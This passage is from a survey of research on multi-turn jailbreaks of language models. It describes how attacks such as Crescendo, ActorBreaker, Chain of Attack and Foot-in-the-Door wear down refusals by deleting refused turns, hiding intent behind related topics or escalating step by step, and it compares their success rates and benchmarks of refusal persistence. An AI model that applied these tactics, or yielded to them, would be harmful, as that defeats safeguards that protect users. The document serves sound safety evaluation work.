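Whenever the target refused, the program deleted the refused question from the history and tried a different one, up to ten times. Many chat products let users do the same by editing an earlier message. In Wolf and colleagues' theory of conversations, each well-behaved reply in the history makes another more likely, so an attacker who deletes the refusals removes that protection and keeps only the replies that helped. When Russinovich and colleagues turned deletion off, the attack still reached some goals in every run, but others became hard to reach, and allowing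 more rounds only partly made up for this.

They also tested whether the history matters, using a mild example in which three messages led Llama-2-70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They measured the probability that a reply began with "Sure", which usually meant compliance, or with "I", which usually meant refusal. The third message had a 17.3% chance of success when only the second came before it, and a 99.9% chance when both the first and second did. The final message was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the history, a small case of erosion.

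The attack needed both the earlier turns and a request that referred back to them. When the researchers changed the third message to name the word instead of pointing back to the model's reply, the chance of success fell below 1%, even with both earlier turns in place. This result comes from one example on one old model, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to the rest.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, also rely on accumulated context, but they measure progress with embeddings. If $O$ is the harmful goal and $r_t$ the reply at turn $t$, the attacking program computes

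$$S(t) = \text{sim}(O, r_t)$$

and wants this number to rise at every turn. A filter of the kind described earlier blocks text that comes too close to a forbidden description, whereas this attack uses the same measurement to steer towards one. If a reply fails to bring the conversation closer to the goal, the program rewrites its message or goes back a turn. It also checks what the target would have replied to the same message with no history, to see whether the earlier turns are helping.

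Yang and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-3.5 and four small open models, using two sets of 50 goals, at most five rounds per conversation, and GPT-3.5 as the judge. Success ranged from 28% to 96%, depending on the model and the set. Averaged over all models and both sets, conversations planned in advance succeeded on about 24% of goals, and those that adapted to the replies on about 70%. PAIR, an older method that keeps rewriting a single message in response to the target's answers, reached about 58%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from feedback and the extra tries that come with it, and much less from spreading the request over several turns.

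*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ActorBreaker, originally called ActorAttack, which is designed to hide the attacker's intent. An attacking model lists people, books, organisations and other things connected with the harmful goal, which the paper calls "actors" after a theory by the sociologist Bruno Latour. The attacker picks one and asks a series of ordinary questions that lead from it towards the goal. If the forbidden subject were the secret of a stage trick, for instance, the questions might begin with the magician who invented it, move on to his career and equipment, and end with what he did on stage.

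Ren and colleagues argue that safety training covers openly harmful requests but not the harmless topics around them, which is close to what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation. As evidence, Ren's team ran the attackers' messages through Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. It rated ActorBreaker's messages much less likely to be unsafe than the original requests, and also less likely than Crescendo's. In later turns, Chain of Attack's messages scored lower still, but that attack did worse because its conversations had drifted away from the goal.

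The experiment used goals from HarmBench and six models. For each goal, the attacker had three actors and up to five messages per conversation. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The average attack success rate was 77.7%. The attack succeeded on 60% of goals against OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, while no other attack in the comparison exceeded 14%. In one published example, o1-preview's reasoning first mentioned OpenAI's content policies and then listed how to fulfil the request.

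Unlike Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker needed little feedback from the target. Its attacking model writes the whole conversation in advance, including the target's predicted replies. On the five models where Ren and colleagues tested both fixed conversations and ones adapted to the target's real replies, the fixed conversations succeeded on 72.7% of goals and the adapted ones on 81.2%. ActorBreaker may have needed less feedback because its attacking model was GPT-4o, which probably predicts another model's replies far better than the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model used in Chain of Attack.

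Ren and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation. On GPT-4o, raising the limit from two messages to five increased success from 51% to 84.5%. On Llama-3-8B, success rose only from 67% to 79%. They conclude that models are more vulnerable in longer conversations, but also say that more messages give the attacker more ways to succeed, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Adding starting points had a similar effect without making any conversation longer. On GPT-4o, using all six types of actor instead of one raised success from 44% to 80% of goals.

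### What human attackers found

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) used people to carry on the conversation, whereas the experiments above used a program. Most of these people were professional testers who had worked on at least three leading models before release. Scale AI published the successful conversations as a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), which contains 2,912 prompts across 537 conversations, an average of about 5.4 prompts per conversation.

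The targets were four versions of Llama-3-8B, each with a different defence:

- RR changes the model's internal activations so that harmful content disrupts its output.
- CYGNET, a commercial model from the company Gray Swan AI, uses a related method.
- LAT trains the model against disturbances to its internal activations.
- DERTA trains the model to break off and refuse even when it has already started a harmful reply.

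The testers worked through 240 HarmBench goals in an ordinary chat window. They had no access to the model's internals and could not write its replies. Each tester had 30 minutes per goal, and up to three could try the same one. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o approved it. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the conversations reviewers had accepted.

Human attackers succeeded on 51.7% of goals against RR, 70.4% against CYGNET, 75.4% against LAT and 87.9% against DERTA. For comparison, Li, Han and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three open defences and counted a goal as achieved if any of the six succeeded. The combined success rates were 8.3% against RR, 10.0% against LAT and 68.3% against DERTA. For CYGNET, they quoted its developers' own tests, in which comparable attacks never succeeded.

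The paper's abstract summarises these results as more than 70% success against defences that have reported single-digit rates under automated attack. That is fair for LAT and CYGNET, but the success rate against RR was well below 70%, and in the researchers' own tests all six automated attacks succeeded against DERTA on at least 16% of goals.

CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR did, but people broke it more often, so a developer who compared only automated scores would have picked the defence that did worse against people. The scores come from different test set-ups, and the skill of the testers may have varied. Automated attacks had more trouble than people did in some categories, including harassment and bullying.

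The testers' comments suggest that they did better because they worked out what set off each defence and adjusted, which an automated attack with a fixed method cannot do. RR reacted strongly to particular terms, so the testers changed their vocabulary. One kind of wordplay worked so well against DERTA and CYGNET that some testers used it wherever they could, but it was almost useless against LAT.

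Plain requests succeeded against all four defences, as did disguising the harmful part of a message and building up to it through harmless-looking turns. One tester advised trying a direct request on DERTA before anything more roundabout. About 8% of the successful HarmBench conversations took only one turn.

The comments also describe how each defence behaved after a refusal. With DERTA, testers could often persuade the model to comply, and one noticed that it responded to repeated requests. Once LAT started refusing, it tended to keep refusing, even when the next question was harmless. RR began to produce gibberish, and testers had to return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again. These are impressions, not measurements, but they fit the idea that a refusal left in the history can protect the model. The testers also found that this behaviour made the defences irritating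 to use. One said RR could break down over a question about what doctors do, because the answer would eventually mention disease.

Li, Han and colleagues ran a separate test on a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology through machine unlearning. The testers had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours in total. Their success rate on a set of 43 questions was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all the automated attacks combined. It was still lower than their success rate against any of the HarmBench defences, possibly because few of the testers had training in the subject.

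The study doesn't show how much of the human advantage came from having several turns, because it compares people who had several turns with programs that had one. People limited to a single message might also have beaten the programs, and the researchers suggest testing this. They warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison. Russinovich and colleagues found limited evidence that people contribute something beyond the extra turns. Their automated Crescendo failed on nine of the 100 HarmBench goals, and they achieved all nine when they took over by hand.

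### Attacks since 2025

By 2025 most new attacks were automated, and their designers compared them with Crescendo and ActorBreaker. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) bases its attack on commitment and takes its name from a finding in psychology that people who agree to a small favour become more willing to agree to a large one. In the classic experiment, residents who had put up a small sign about safe driving were later much more willing to accept a very large one.

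The attack uses a second model to write twelve requests of increasing severity. After a refusal, the attack deletes the refused request and looks for a smaller step. If the target's last reply was more cautious than the request called for, the attack prompts the target to revise that reply before sending the next request. This pattern would defeat a filter that compares each request only with the last one it allowed.

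Weng and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 100 goals from JailbreakBench, another public test set, and 80 from HarmBench. They made three attempts per goal and used GPT-4o as the judge. The average ASR was 94% on JailbreakBench and 91% on HarmBench. GPT-4o had the lowest rates, at 88% and 84%. The attack used about 16 messages per goal.

The psychology is an analogy, and the success rates don't show that models feel anything like the pressure to be consistent that people may feel. A model trained to continue text plausibly would also tend to follow a mildly harmful reply with a slightly worse one, because such texts usually go on that way. More turns also don't automatically make an attack stronger. In the same experiment, the best single-turn method, ReNeLLM, which has a language model rewrite the request and place it in another scenario, averaged 75% and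 61%, ahead of the multi-turn methods ActorBreaker (59% and 55%) and Chain of Attack (28% and 25%).

*X-Teaming* (2025) is the clearest example of adaptation to refusals. It uses several cooperating models, some to plan the conversation, some to write and improve the messages, and some to check the results. According to Zhang and colleagues, each plan specifies a persona, a context, an approach and the content of each turn. The attacker revises its messages using written criticism of earlier ones, and if the last turn still fails, it starts again with a different plan. The method doesn't depend on a theory of why models yield, since it can try many approaches and keep whatever works. However, the result is hard to interpret because every new plan is also another attempt.

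*SEMA* (2026) instead trains a model to write all the user's messages in advance, without seeing the target's replies. It rewards the model for conversations that stay on the original goal and succeed, judged only by the target's last reply. *SEMA* reports the highest single-attempt success rate of all the methods it compares, for each combination of test set, target and judge, and its attacks also work on models it did not train against. Together with the results from ActorBreaker's fixed conversations, this suggests that models broadly share these vulnerabilities, and that an attack can do well without adapting to the particular target.

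*ICON* (2026), another attack, cites *Analogy-Based Multi-Turn Jailbreak against Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025). The cited paper's title suggests that its attack is closest to those that hide their intent, since an analogy lets a person discuss one thing in terms of another.

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. A 2026 review by Li and colleagues gives newer figures, including a test of ActorBreaker under its original name. The attack's main line of questions succeeded on 77% of goals from JailbreakBench against DeepSeek-V3, 54% against GPT-4o, 47% against Llama-3.3-70B and 27% against Gemini-3.1-Flash. Gemini is the newest and most resistant of the four, which might reflect better safety training. But four models from four companies are too few to establish a trend, and none of them is a current flagship.

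In their review, Li and colleagues also tested the attack without the chain of reasoning that leads from the harmless opening to the goal, and success dropped substantially on every model. Adding more starting points helped at first, then made less and less difference. They conclude that the chain accounts for most of the attack's success because it makes the harmful request look like the natural end of a legitimate discussion, while extra starting points mainly improve the odds of finding a conversation that works.

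### The figures side by side

Each row of the table gives results as the researchers reported them.

| Attack | Year | Target models | Set-up | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack (Yang and colleagues) | 2024 | GPT-3.5, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B, ChatGLM2-6B, Baichuan2-7B | Two sets of 50 goals; 5 rounds; GPT-3.5 as judge | 28% to 96% |
| Crescendo (Russinovich and colleagues) | 2024 | GPT-4, Gemini Pro | 50 AdvBench goals; 10 rounds, 10 runs; GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4: 56.2% of runs, 98% of goals; Gemini Pro: 82.6% of runs, 100% of goals |
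| Human testers, MHJ (Li, Han and colleagues) | 2024 | Llama-3-8B with four different defences | 240 HarmBench goals; up to three people, 30 minutes each; human reviewers and GPT-4o as judges | 51.7% to 87.9% |
| ActorBreaker (Ren and colleagues) | 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | HarmBench goals; three conversations of up to 5 messages; GPT-4o as judge | 60% to 85.5%; average 77.7% |
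| Foot-in-the-Door (Weng and colleagues) | 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 100 JailbreakBench and 80 HarmBench goals; 12 levels, three attempts; GPT-4o as judge | Averages 94% and 91% |
| ActorBreaker, retested (Li and colleagues) | 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini-3.1-Flash | JailbreakBench goals | 27% to 77% |

The rows differ in almost everything that affects the result, so we can't conclude from the last column that Foot-in-the-Door is the strongest attack or that human testers are among the weakest.

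Crescendo's 56.2% on GPT-4 is the share of runs that succeeded, while the human testers' figures are the share of goals achieved. Crescendo's rate by that measure is 98%.

The choice of judge can affect the success rate just as much. Ren and colleagues had several judges score ActorBreaker's results on Llama-3-8B. Llama Guard 2 counted 58% as successes, GPT-4o 74%, a majority of ten human annotators 80%, and OpenAI's moderation service 100%. Across the three target models in this check, GPT-4o came within six points of the human verdict, which is a good reason to prefer it to the other two automatic judges. Still, GPT-4o's results vary with its instructions. Ren and colleagues count only the top score on a five-point scale as a success, while Weng and colleagues ask whether the reply is harmful and whether it matches the original request.

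Researchers usually try to solve these problems by running older attacks alongside their own, with the same goals and the same judge. This is better than comparing results from separate papers, but older attacks tend to do worse when other researchers run them. ActorBreaker succeeded on 84.5% of goals against GPT-4o in its designers' own test, but Weng and colleagues measured 52% and 53% on their two sets of goals, and Li and colleagues later measured 54%. Chain of Attack scored 58% and 68% on GPT-3.5 in its original paper, but 25.5% when Ren and colleagues ran it on the same family of models.

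Tighter limits on the attacks may account for part of this. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) runs Crescendo with five turns and one deleted refusal, where the original allowed ten of each, and gives ActorBreaker one actor instead of three. Such limits are practical because long attacks on commercial models are expensive. Missing code is another problem, since researchers who rebuild an attack from its published description may end up with a weaker one. Li, Han and colleagues left Crescendo out of their comparison because its code was not yet available. *X-Teaming* still described it as closed-source in 2025, although Russinovich and colleagues have since released their version in PyRIT, an open toolkit.

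Finally, the targets differ, sometimes even when they share a model name. Foot-in-the-Door succeeded on 98% and 93% of goals against the ordinary release of Llama-3-8B, while human testers achieved success rates between 51.7% and 87.9% against versions with added defences. Nobody in either study tested the automated attack on the defended versions or the human testers on the ordinary release, so the two results cannot show which attacker is better.

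## What happens to refusals when a user keeps asking

Most attack programs stop at the first success, so an attack success rate doesn't show whether the model would have kept complying or gone back to refusing. Some researchers instead continue the conversation and have a judge label every reply.

They can summarise the labels in two ways. Let $s_{i,t}$ be 1 if the reply at turn $t$ of conversation $i$ is safe and 0 if it isn't. Over $n$ conversations, the safe-reply rate is

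$$\text{rate}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_{i,t}$$

and survival, the share of conversations with no unsafe reply so far, is

$$\text{survival}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \prod_{k=1}^{t} s_{i,k}$$

If the host of the guessing game reveals the word at turn three and then declines to repeat it at turn four, the conversation counts towards the safe-reply rate at turn four but not towards survival. The safe-reply rate can therefore recover after a failure, while survival never rises. Survival falls even when a model has the same small chance of failing at every turn. The success rate of an attacker with $t$ turns is one minus survival, so a rising success rate is weak evidence of erosion. A falling safe-reply rate is better evidence, although changes in the user's messages could also explain it.

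### Conversations of up to 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, used conversations far longer than the ten or so turns usual in attack experiments. They tested three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. The two harmful goals were to get specialised medical advice, such as doses, that should come from a professional, and to get dangerous information about building weapons.

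A second copy of the same model played the user, so the user was no more capable than the model it was pressing. This copy was instructed to keep pursuing the goal. Meta's Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

Salmani and Lewis count messages instead of turns. The opening request has depth 0, the model's reply has depth 1, and the user's next message has depth 2. Depth 11 is therefore the sixth reply, and depth 101 is the 51st.

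In the short conversations, the program wrote two versions of every message and continued from both, giving a complete tree of $2^{11}$, or 2,048, paths to depth 11. Salmani and Lewis built ten trees for each combination of model and goal. A complete tree to depth 101 would be too large to generate, so for the long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths per combination. They continued each conversation even after an unsafe reply. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

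| Model | Goal | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 38–61% at the sixth reply and 15–44% at the 51st. Most of the drop came in the first five exchanges after the opening one, when the rate fell by 39 to 57 points. It fell by only 16 to 23 more points over the next 45 exchanges.

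The exact percentages are less reliable than one would expect from the sample sizes. Each tree has only two first replies, so ten trees give 20 first replies per combination, and 85% means 17 out of 20. The 2,048 replies at the bottom of a tree all descend from those two, so they are far from independent. Still, a fall of this size in all six combinations is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Salmani and Lewis also had Llama Guard label the user's messages, which became milder as the conversation went on. From about depth 30 or 40, Llama Guard labeled roughly half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the model's replies kept getting less safe. If the model reacted only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions stay in the history and make further ones more likely.

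Salmani and Lewis point out that a message Llama Guard labels safe may still continue the harmful request. They also warn that a judge that reads the whole conversation may mark a reply as unsafe because of the harmful text around it. They mention comparing judgments made with and without the earlier conversation but report no figures.

The study describes its results as a proof of concept. It used one judge, with no human check, and tested only two goals, so it can't show how common such declines are. The number of turns, the amount of user text and the model's own earlier replies also grew together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the declines.

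### Refusals that harden

In some experiments, refusals became firmer as the user persisted. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) set out to measure what he called guardrail degradation by scoring each reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). His attacker was a version of Llama-3.1-70B that he had trained to write attacks. For each of five goals, it held one conversation of up to ten rounds with each of three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). The same three models also served as judges.

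The attack succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three of them on the opening message. The fourth success came in round two, after the attacker presented a refused request as a security-awareness exercise. In the other 11 conversations, the scores varied at first, then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten.

This is a small pilot, and its design makes late rounds look safe. Each conversation ended as soon as the attack succeeded, so only conversations without an earlier success could reach round ten. The design doesn't fully explain the result, because a score could have risen gradually from 1 to 3 without ending the conversation, and Owiredu-Ashley saw no such rise.

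The attacker was also unreliable. It had been trained on single messages, and in trial runs of 30 turns it drifted from its goal after about 15 and began thanking the target for its insights. He shortened the conversations and told the attacker not to copy the target's tone. Similar drift might help explain why the simulated user's messages grew milder in Salmani and Lewis's long conversations.

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) provides much more data. It extended 466 medical questions that a chatbot should handle carefully, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound, into four-turn conversations. The simulated patient might add that no doctor is available, then that a nurse recommended the treatment, then that they are terrified of losing an arm. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as unsafe.

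The fixed follow-ups used urgency, then claims of authority, then emotional pressure. A second version kept this order but reworded each message to suit the previous reply. In the live attack, GPT-4o-mini selected tactics based on the conversation. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies.

| Model tested | Follow-up messages | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
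| GPT-4.1-mini | Fixed | 34.5 | 50.9 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reworded to suit the replies | 34.3 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Live attacker | 34.8 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Live attacker | 31.8 | 28.3 | 10.5 | 4.1 |

For GPT-4.1-mini, rewording the request made almost no difference by turn four, while letting the attacker choose its tactics added 19 points. Even so, about half of the live attacker's messages at turn two only restated the request.

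Sheoran and Hao call this pattern "compliance creep", but under the live attack, nearly all of the rise in GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe replies came between turns one and two, and the rate then held steady. The starting rate also varied a lot by subject. Unsafe replies to questions that invited health misinformation started at 15% and rose to 84%, while unsafe replies to questions that asked for a diagnosis started at 70% and rose to 85%.

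Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, gave fewer unsafe replies as conversations continued, from about 148 at turn one to 19 at turn four. It must therefore have returned to safe replies in most of the conversations where its first reply was unsafe. It explicitly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its replies at turn one and 38.8% at turn four. This looks like the protective effect of history in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, although the later messages may also have been easier to refuse because they were more obviously manipulative.

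Claude's rate of unsafe replies also depended on which model wrote the follow-ups. At turn two, 49.4% of replies were unsafe when another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the follow-ups, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. The later turns of the test with Claude as the attacker are unusable because the attacking Claude increasingly refused to write attacks, in 54% of conversations by turn four, and the program passed its refusals to the target as if a patient had sent them.

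Sheoran and Hao then added a classifier to GPT-4.1-mini. The classifier read each user message along with the history and labelled the message as benign or as one of five medical risks. If it detected a risk, the program inserted a note before the message, naming the risk and describing the expected behaviour.

With these notes, the rate of unsafe replies at turn four fell from 78.8% to 26.6%, though it was still 46.1% at turn two. The classifier's accuracy at naming the right category fell from 95.5% to 48.5% over four turns, but it still detected some kind of risk in at least 93% of cases at every turn. A note about the wrong risk apparently helped too.

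The defence also raised false alarms. The classifier, which itself ran on GPT-4.1-mini, flagged 45% of 100 harmless prompts, and a version on Claude Sonnet flagged 16%. Sheoran and Hao regard these false alarms as the main obstacle to using the defence in practice. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, so the rate for ordinary patients would probably be lower. A flag only adds a note, so a flagged patient may still get a useful answer.

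### Refusing once and continuing to refuse

Repeated requests show how a model responds when a user rewords a request it refused, gives a reason for it, or claims permission. A model that reacts mainly to certain words could do well on the first request and badly on the next version. In Sheoran and Hao's test, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same at turn one but were 75 points apart by turn four.

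*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measures persistence separately. It tests agents, models that can act through tools, for example by sharing files. In one scenario, the agent may send a confidential report outside the company only with a manager's current approval. A simulated user asks for the report and, if the agent refuses, may claim that a manager has already approved. The test checks mainly what the agent did, so a cautious reply doesn't count as safe if the agent shared the file anyway. The benchmark covers 13 models and more than 2,500 conversations, averaging 14.7 turns.

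The post-refusal failure rate is

$$\text{PFR} = \frac{N_{\text{refused, then unsafe}}}{N_{\text{refused}}}$$

where $N_{\text{refused}}$ counts the adversarial conversations in which the agent initially refused the critical request. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Initial refusals (%) | Post-refusal failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 8 |
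| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36 | 47 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20 | 60 |

Models are best compared by the share of their refusals that they later abandon. GPT-4o refused and later gave way in 15% of all adversarial conversations, and Mistral Large 3 did so in 12%. Mistral's lower figure doesn't show that it was steadier, because it refused far less often.

The two lowest failure rates are approximate at best. In one of the paper's tables, GPT-5.6 Sol refused and then acted unsafely in 4% of adversarial conversations, but in another, its total rate of unsafe outcomes is 2%. A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so either the tables draw on different conversations or one of them is wrong. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, 6% and 4%, conflict in the same way. Errors of this size would not close the gap between these two models and Claude Haiku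 4.5 or Mistral Large 3.

Asif and colleagues conclude that initial refusal and persistence are separate properties, but the two are closely related in their data. Ranking all 13 models by initial refusals gives nearly the same order as ranking them by post-refusal failure, with only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna swapping places. Comparisons like Sheoran and Hao's, where first-turn scores hid a large difference, are stronger evidence for measuring persistence separately.

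One version of the user could not see the agent's previous reply, so it kept pressing without adjusting. Against that user, GPT-4o ended with an unsafe action in 11% of adversarial conversations, compared with 22% against the adaptive user. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 1% and 4%. Much of the danger therefore comes from what the attacker learns from each reply. It takes a separate calculation to determine how much comes from the history's effect on the model and how much from having more tries.

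Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, wrote 500 three-turn medical conversations and sent the same user messages to eight models, without adapting them to the models' replies. In the first message, the user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks which medicine to take. The next two messages pursue the same plan in another form, such as a hypothetical case or a question about what to ask for at a pharmacy. A reply counts as unsafe if it gives usable guidance, even with a warning.

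The share of replies that were unsafe rose from 26.4% at turn one to 63.0% at turn two, then fell to 53.1% at turn three. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. That figure ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A GPT-4o judge labelled the replies, and its labels matched two physicians' final verdicts on 94.3% of a sample of 1,200. When Jamil and Schmitt compared the models in pairs, the model with fewer unsafe first replies was usually also less likely to give an unsafe reply after a safe start, but the reverse was true in four of the 28 pairs.

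Some of the rise in unsafe replies at turn two may come from models giving the conversation history too little weight, which is the opposite of being worn down by it. For example, a question about what doctors usually prescribe is harmless by itself, and answering it is unsafe only because the user has announced a plan to self-treat. A model that ignored the history would answer the question and fail the test. Models may also have changed course for the better, since 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at turn two had a safe one at turn three.

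*Useless but Safe?* (2026) looked at conversations in which users clarify what they want after the first reply. Conversations that began with a hard refusal ended about as harmful as those that began with partial or near-full compliance. However, a safer first reply predicted a safer conversation overall in the study's statistical model. First-turn scores are therefore a poor guide to how a conversation ends, though they have some predictive value.

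A refusal can also change without any pressure from the user. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters took harmless prompts that models had refused and asked each one four more times. Most refusals held, but for GPT-5.6 Sol, between 1.1% and 29.1% changed, depending on how the experimenters treated replies on which their two judges disagreed. A study in which a refusal gives way at turn two needs to allow for this variation.

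Models may be becoming less likely to give in when a user pushes back. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models in nine scenes of this kind, and newer models held their position more often than older ones. How a model held its position, such as whether it offered an alternative, depended largely on which company made it.

### Giving up a correct "none of the above"

Medical researchers have studied a related behaviour, abstention, in which a model declines to choose an answer because none of the options is right. This differs from refusing a harmful request, where the model may be able to provide what it withholds. A model that stops abstaining and picks an option has made a medical mistake or deferred to the user, but it hasn't necessarily gone against its safety training.

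Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions. To study abstention, they removed the right answer, which made "none of the above" correct. The model first chose between that and one wrong answer. The user then suggested the remaining wrong answers one at a time, each time asking the model to stick or switch. A parallel test used the same procedure to check whether the model kept the right answer. Guo and colleagues measured survival, so a single switch counted as failing the question.

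One study tested models on questions from the US medical licensing exam. It reports that presenting the options one by one, instead of all together, reduced abstention by 32.4 percentage points on average and accuracy by 16.4 points. The study concludes that models are more likely to abandon an abstention than a correct answer.

The 32.4-point figure is doubtful because the paper's abstention table gives the same starting percentages as its accuracy table for every model and question set, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The text also describes Llama 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as abstaining at or below chance when they saw all the options, while the table gives them starting rates of 61% to 74%. The figure probably compares final abstention with initial accuracy, and the real drop may be smaller. The final rates don't depend on the starting figures. On average, models kept 25% of abstentions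 and 41% of correct answers to the end.

Some of the apparent loss of conviction may also be random guessing. After initially abstaining on case studies from American Medical Association journals, Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters switched to a new suggestion about 47% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Guo and colleagues call this blind switching and suspect a trained tendency to agree with users. But a model choosing at random between two options at each of three decisions would keep 12.5% of its abstentions, and these models kept 12.8% to 12.9%. These three models also account for much of the average fall in accuracy on the licensing questions, which would be under 8 points without them. GPT-5.2 was more selective on the same case studies, accepting 93% of correct suggestions and 20% of wrong ones.

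## Whether the conversation or the number of attempts does the damage

Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request 5% of the time, regardless of what came before it in the conversation. An attacker who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, and one who asks fifty times has a 92% chance. A graph of cumulative attack success against the number of turns would therefore climb steeply even if the conversation did not weaken the model's safety limits. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reject, Remember, Retry* that a cumulative success rate cannot fall.

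### Three patterns of failure

Survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live, can help to separate repeated tries from erosion. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies it to conversations with up to eight adversarial follow-ups and looks for the model's first wrong answer. The same definitions work for a first harmful reply. If $T$ is the turn at which that reply comes, the hazard is

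$$h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \ge t)$$

The hazard $h(t)$ is the chance of a first failure at turn $t$ among conversations that have had none so far. The probability that a conversation has no failure through turn $t$ is the product of $1 - h(k)$ over every turn $k$ up to $t$.

Suppose the host of the guessing game rolls a twenty-sided die before each reply and blurts out the word on a one. If the host then recovers and plays on as before, each reply is an independent try. The share of safe replies stays at 95% at every turn, while survival, the chance that the host has not yet said the word, falls as the game goes on.

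If the host keeps talking openly about lanterns after one slip, the hazard is still 5%, but the share of safe replies falls exponentially, because every game that fails stays failed. This pattern can be called lock-in. In erosion, the die loses sides as the game goes on, so the hazard rises among games in which the host has not yet slipped.

Lock-in also involves the history, since the host keeps talking because of the earlier slip. But the history does not contribute to the slip itself, and an attacker who needs only one harmful reply cares mostly about the slip.

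Hazards can mislead when conversations differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all conversations carry a 20% risk of failure per turn and the other half 2%, and that neither risk ever changes. The average hazard starts at 11%. By turn eleven, most of the high-risk conversations have already failed, and the hazard among the remaining conversations is about 4%. The model seems to have become firmer, although no conversation became safer. The same effect can hide a real weakening of the model's safety limits as conversations go on.

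The hazard, or the chance that a model fails at a given step if it hasn't failed already, changes over time in different ways for different models. In a task from *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), a model decides at each simulated minute whether to keep waiting or to eat. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low and nearly flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B mostly failed in the first two or three minutes, if at all. Llama-3.1-8B's hazard peaked early and rose again between minutes 14 and 19, the only pattern of the three that looks like erosion. The task didn't involve jailbreak attempts, so these results show only that one curve won't describe every model.

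### A rough test on one long experiment

Salmani and Lewis let conversations continue after an unsafe reply. They report the share of safe replies at a few points in the conversation, but not the hazard. Their figures still allow a rough test, though the arithmetic below is not theirs. For GPT-OSS-20B and the medical goal, the share of safe replies was 0.90 at the first reply, 0.46 at the sixth and 0.28 at the 51st.

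Independent tries with a fixed chance would have kept the share at 0.90, so they cannot explain the data. Under lock-in, the fall over the five replies after the first implies a constant hazard of

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.46}{0.90}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.126$$

or about 12.6% per reply. Continuing at that rate to the 51st reply gives

$$0.90 \times 0.874^{50} \approx 0.001$$

So about 0.1% of replies should have been safe by then, but Salmani and Lewis observed 28%. If the chance of a first unsafe reply had risen with each turn, and every later reply had also been unsafe, even fewer would have been safe. Either some conversations never produced an unsafe reply, or the model often went back to safe replies.

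One curve fits all three figures:

$$0.28 + 0.62 \times 0.781^{\,t-1}$$

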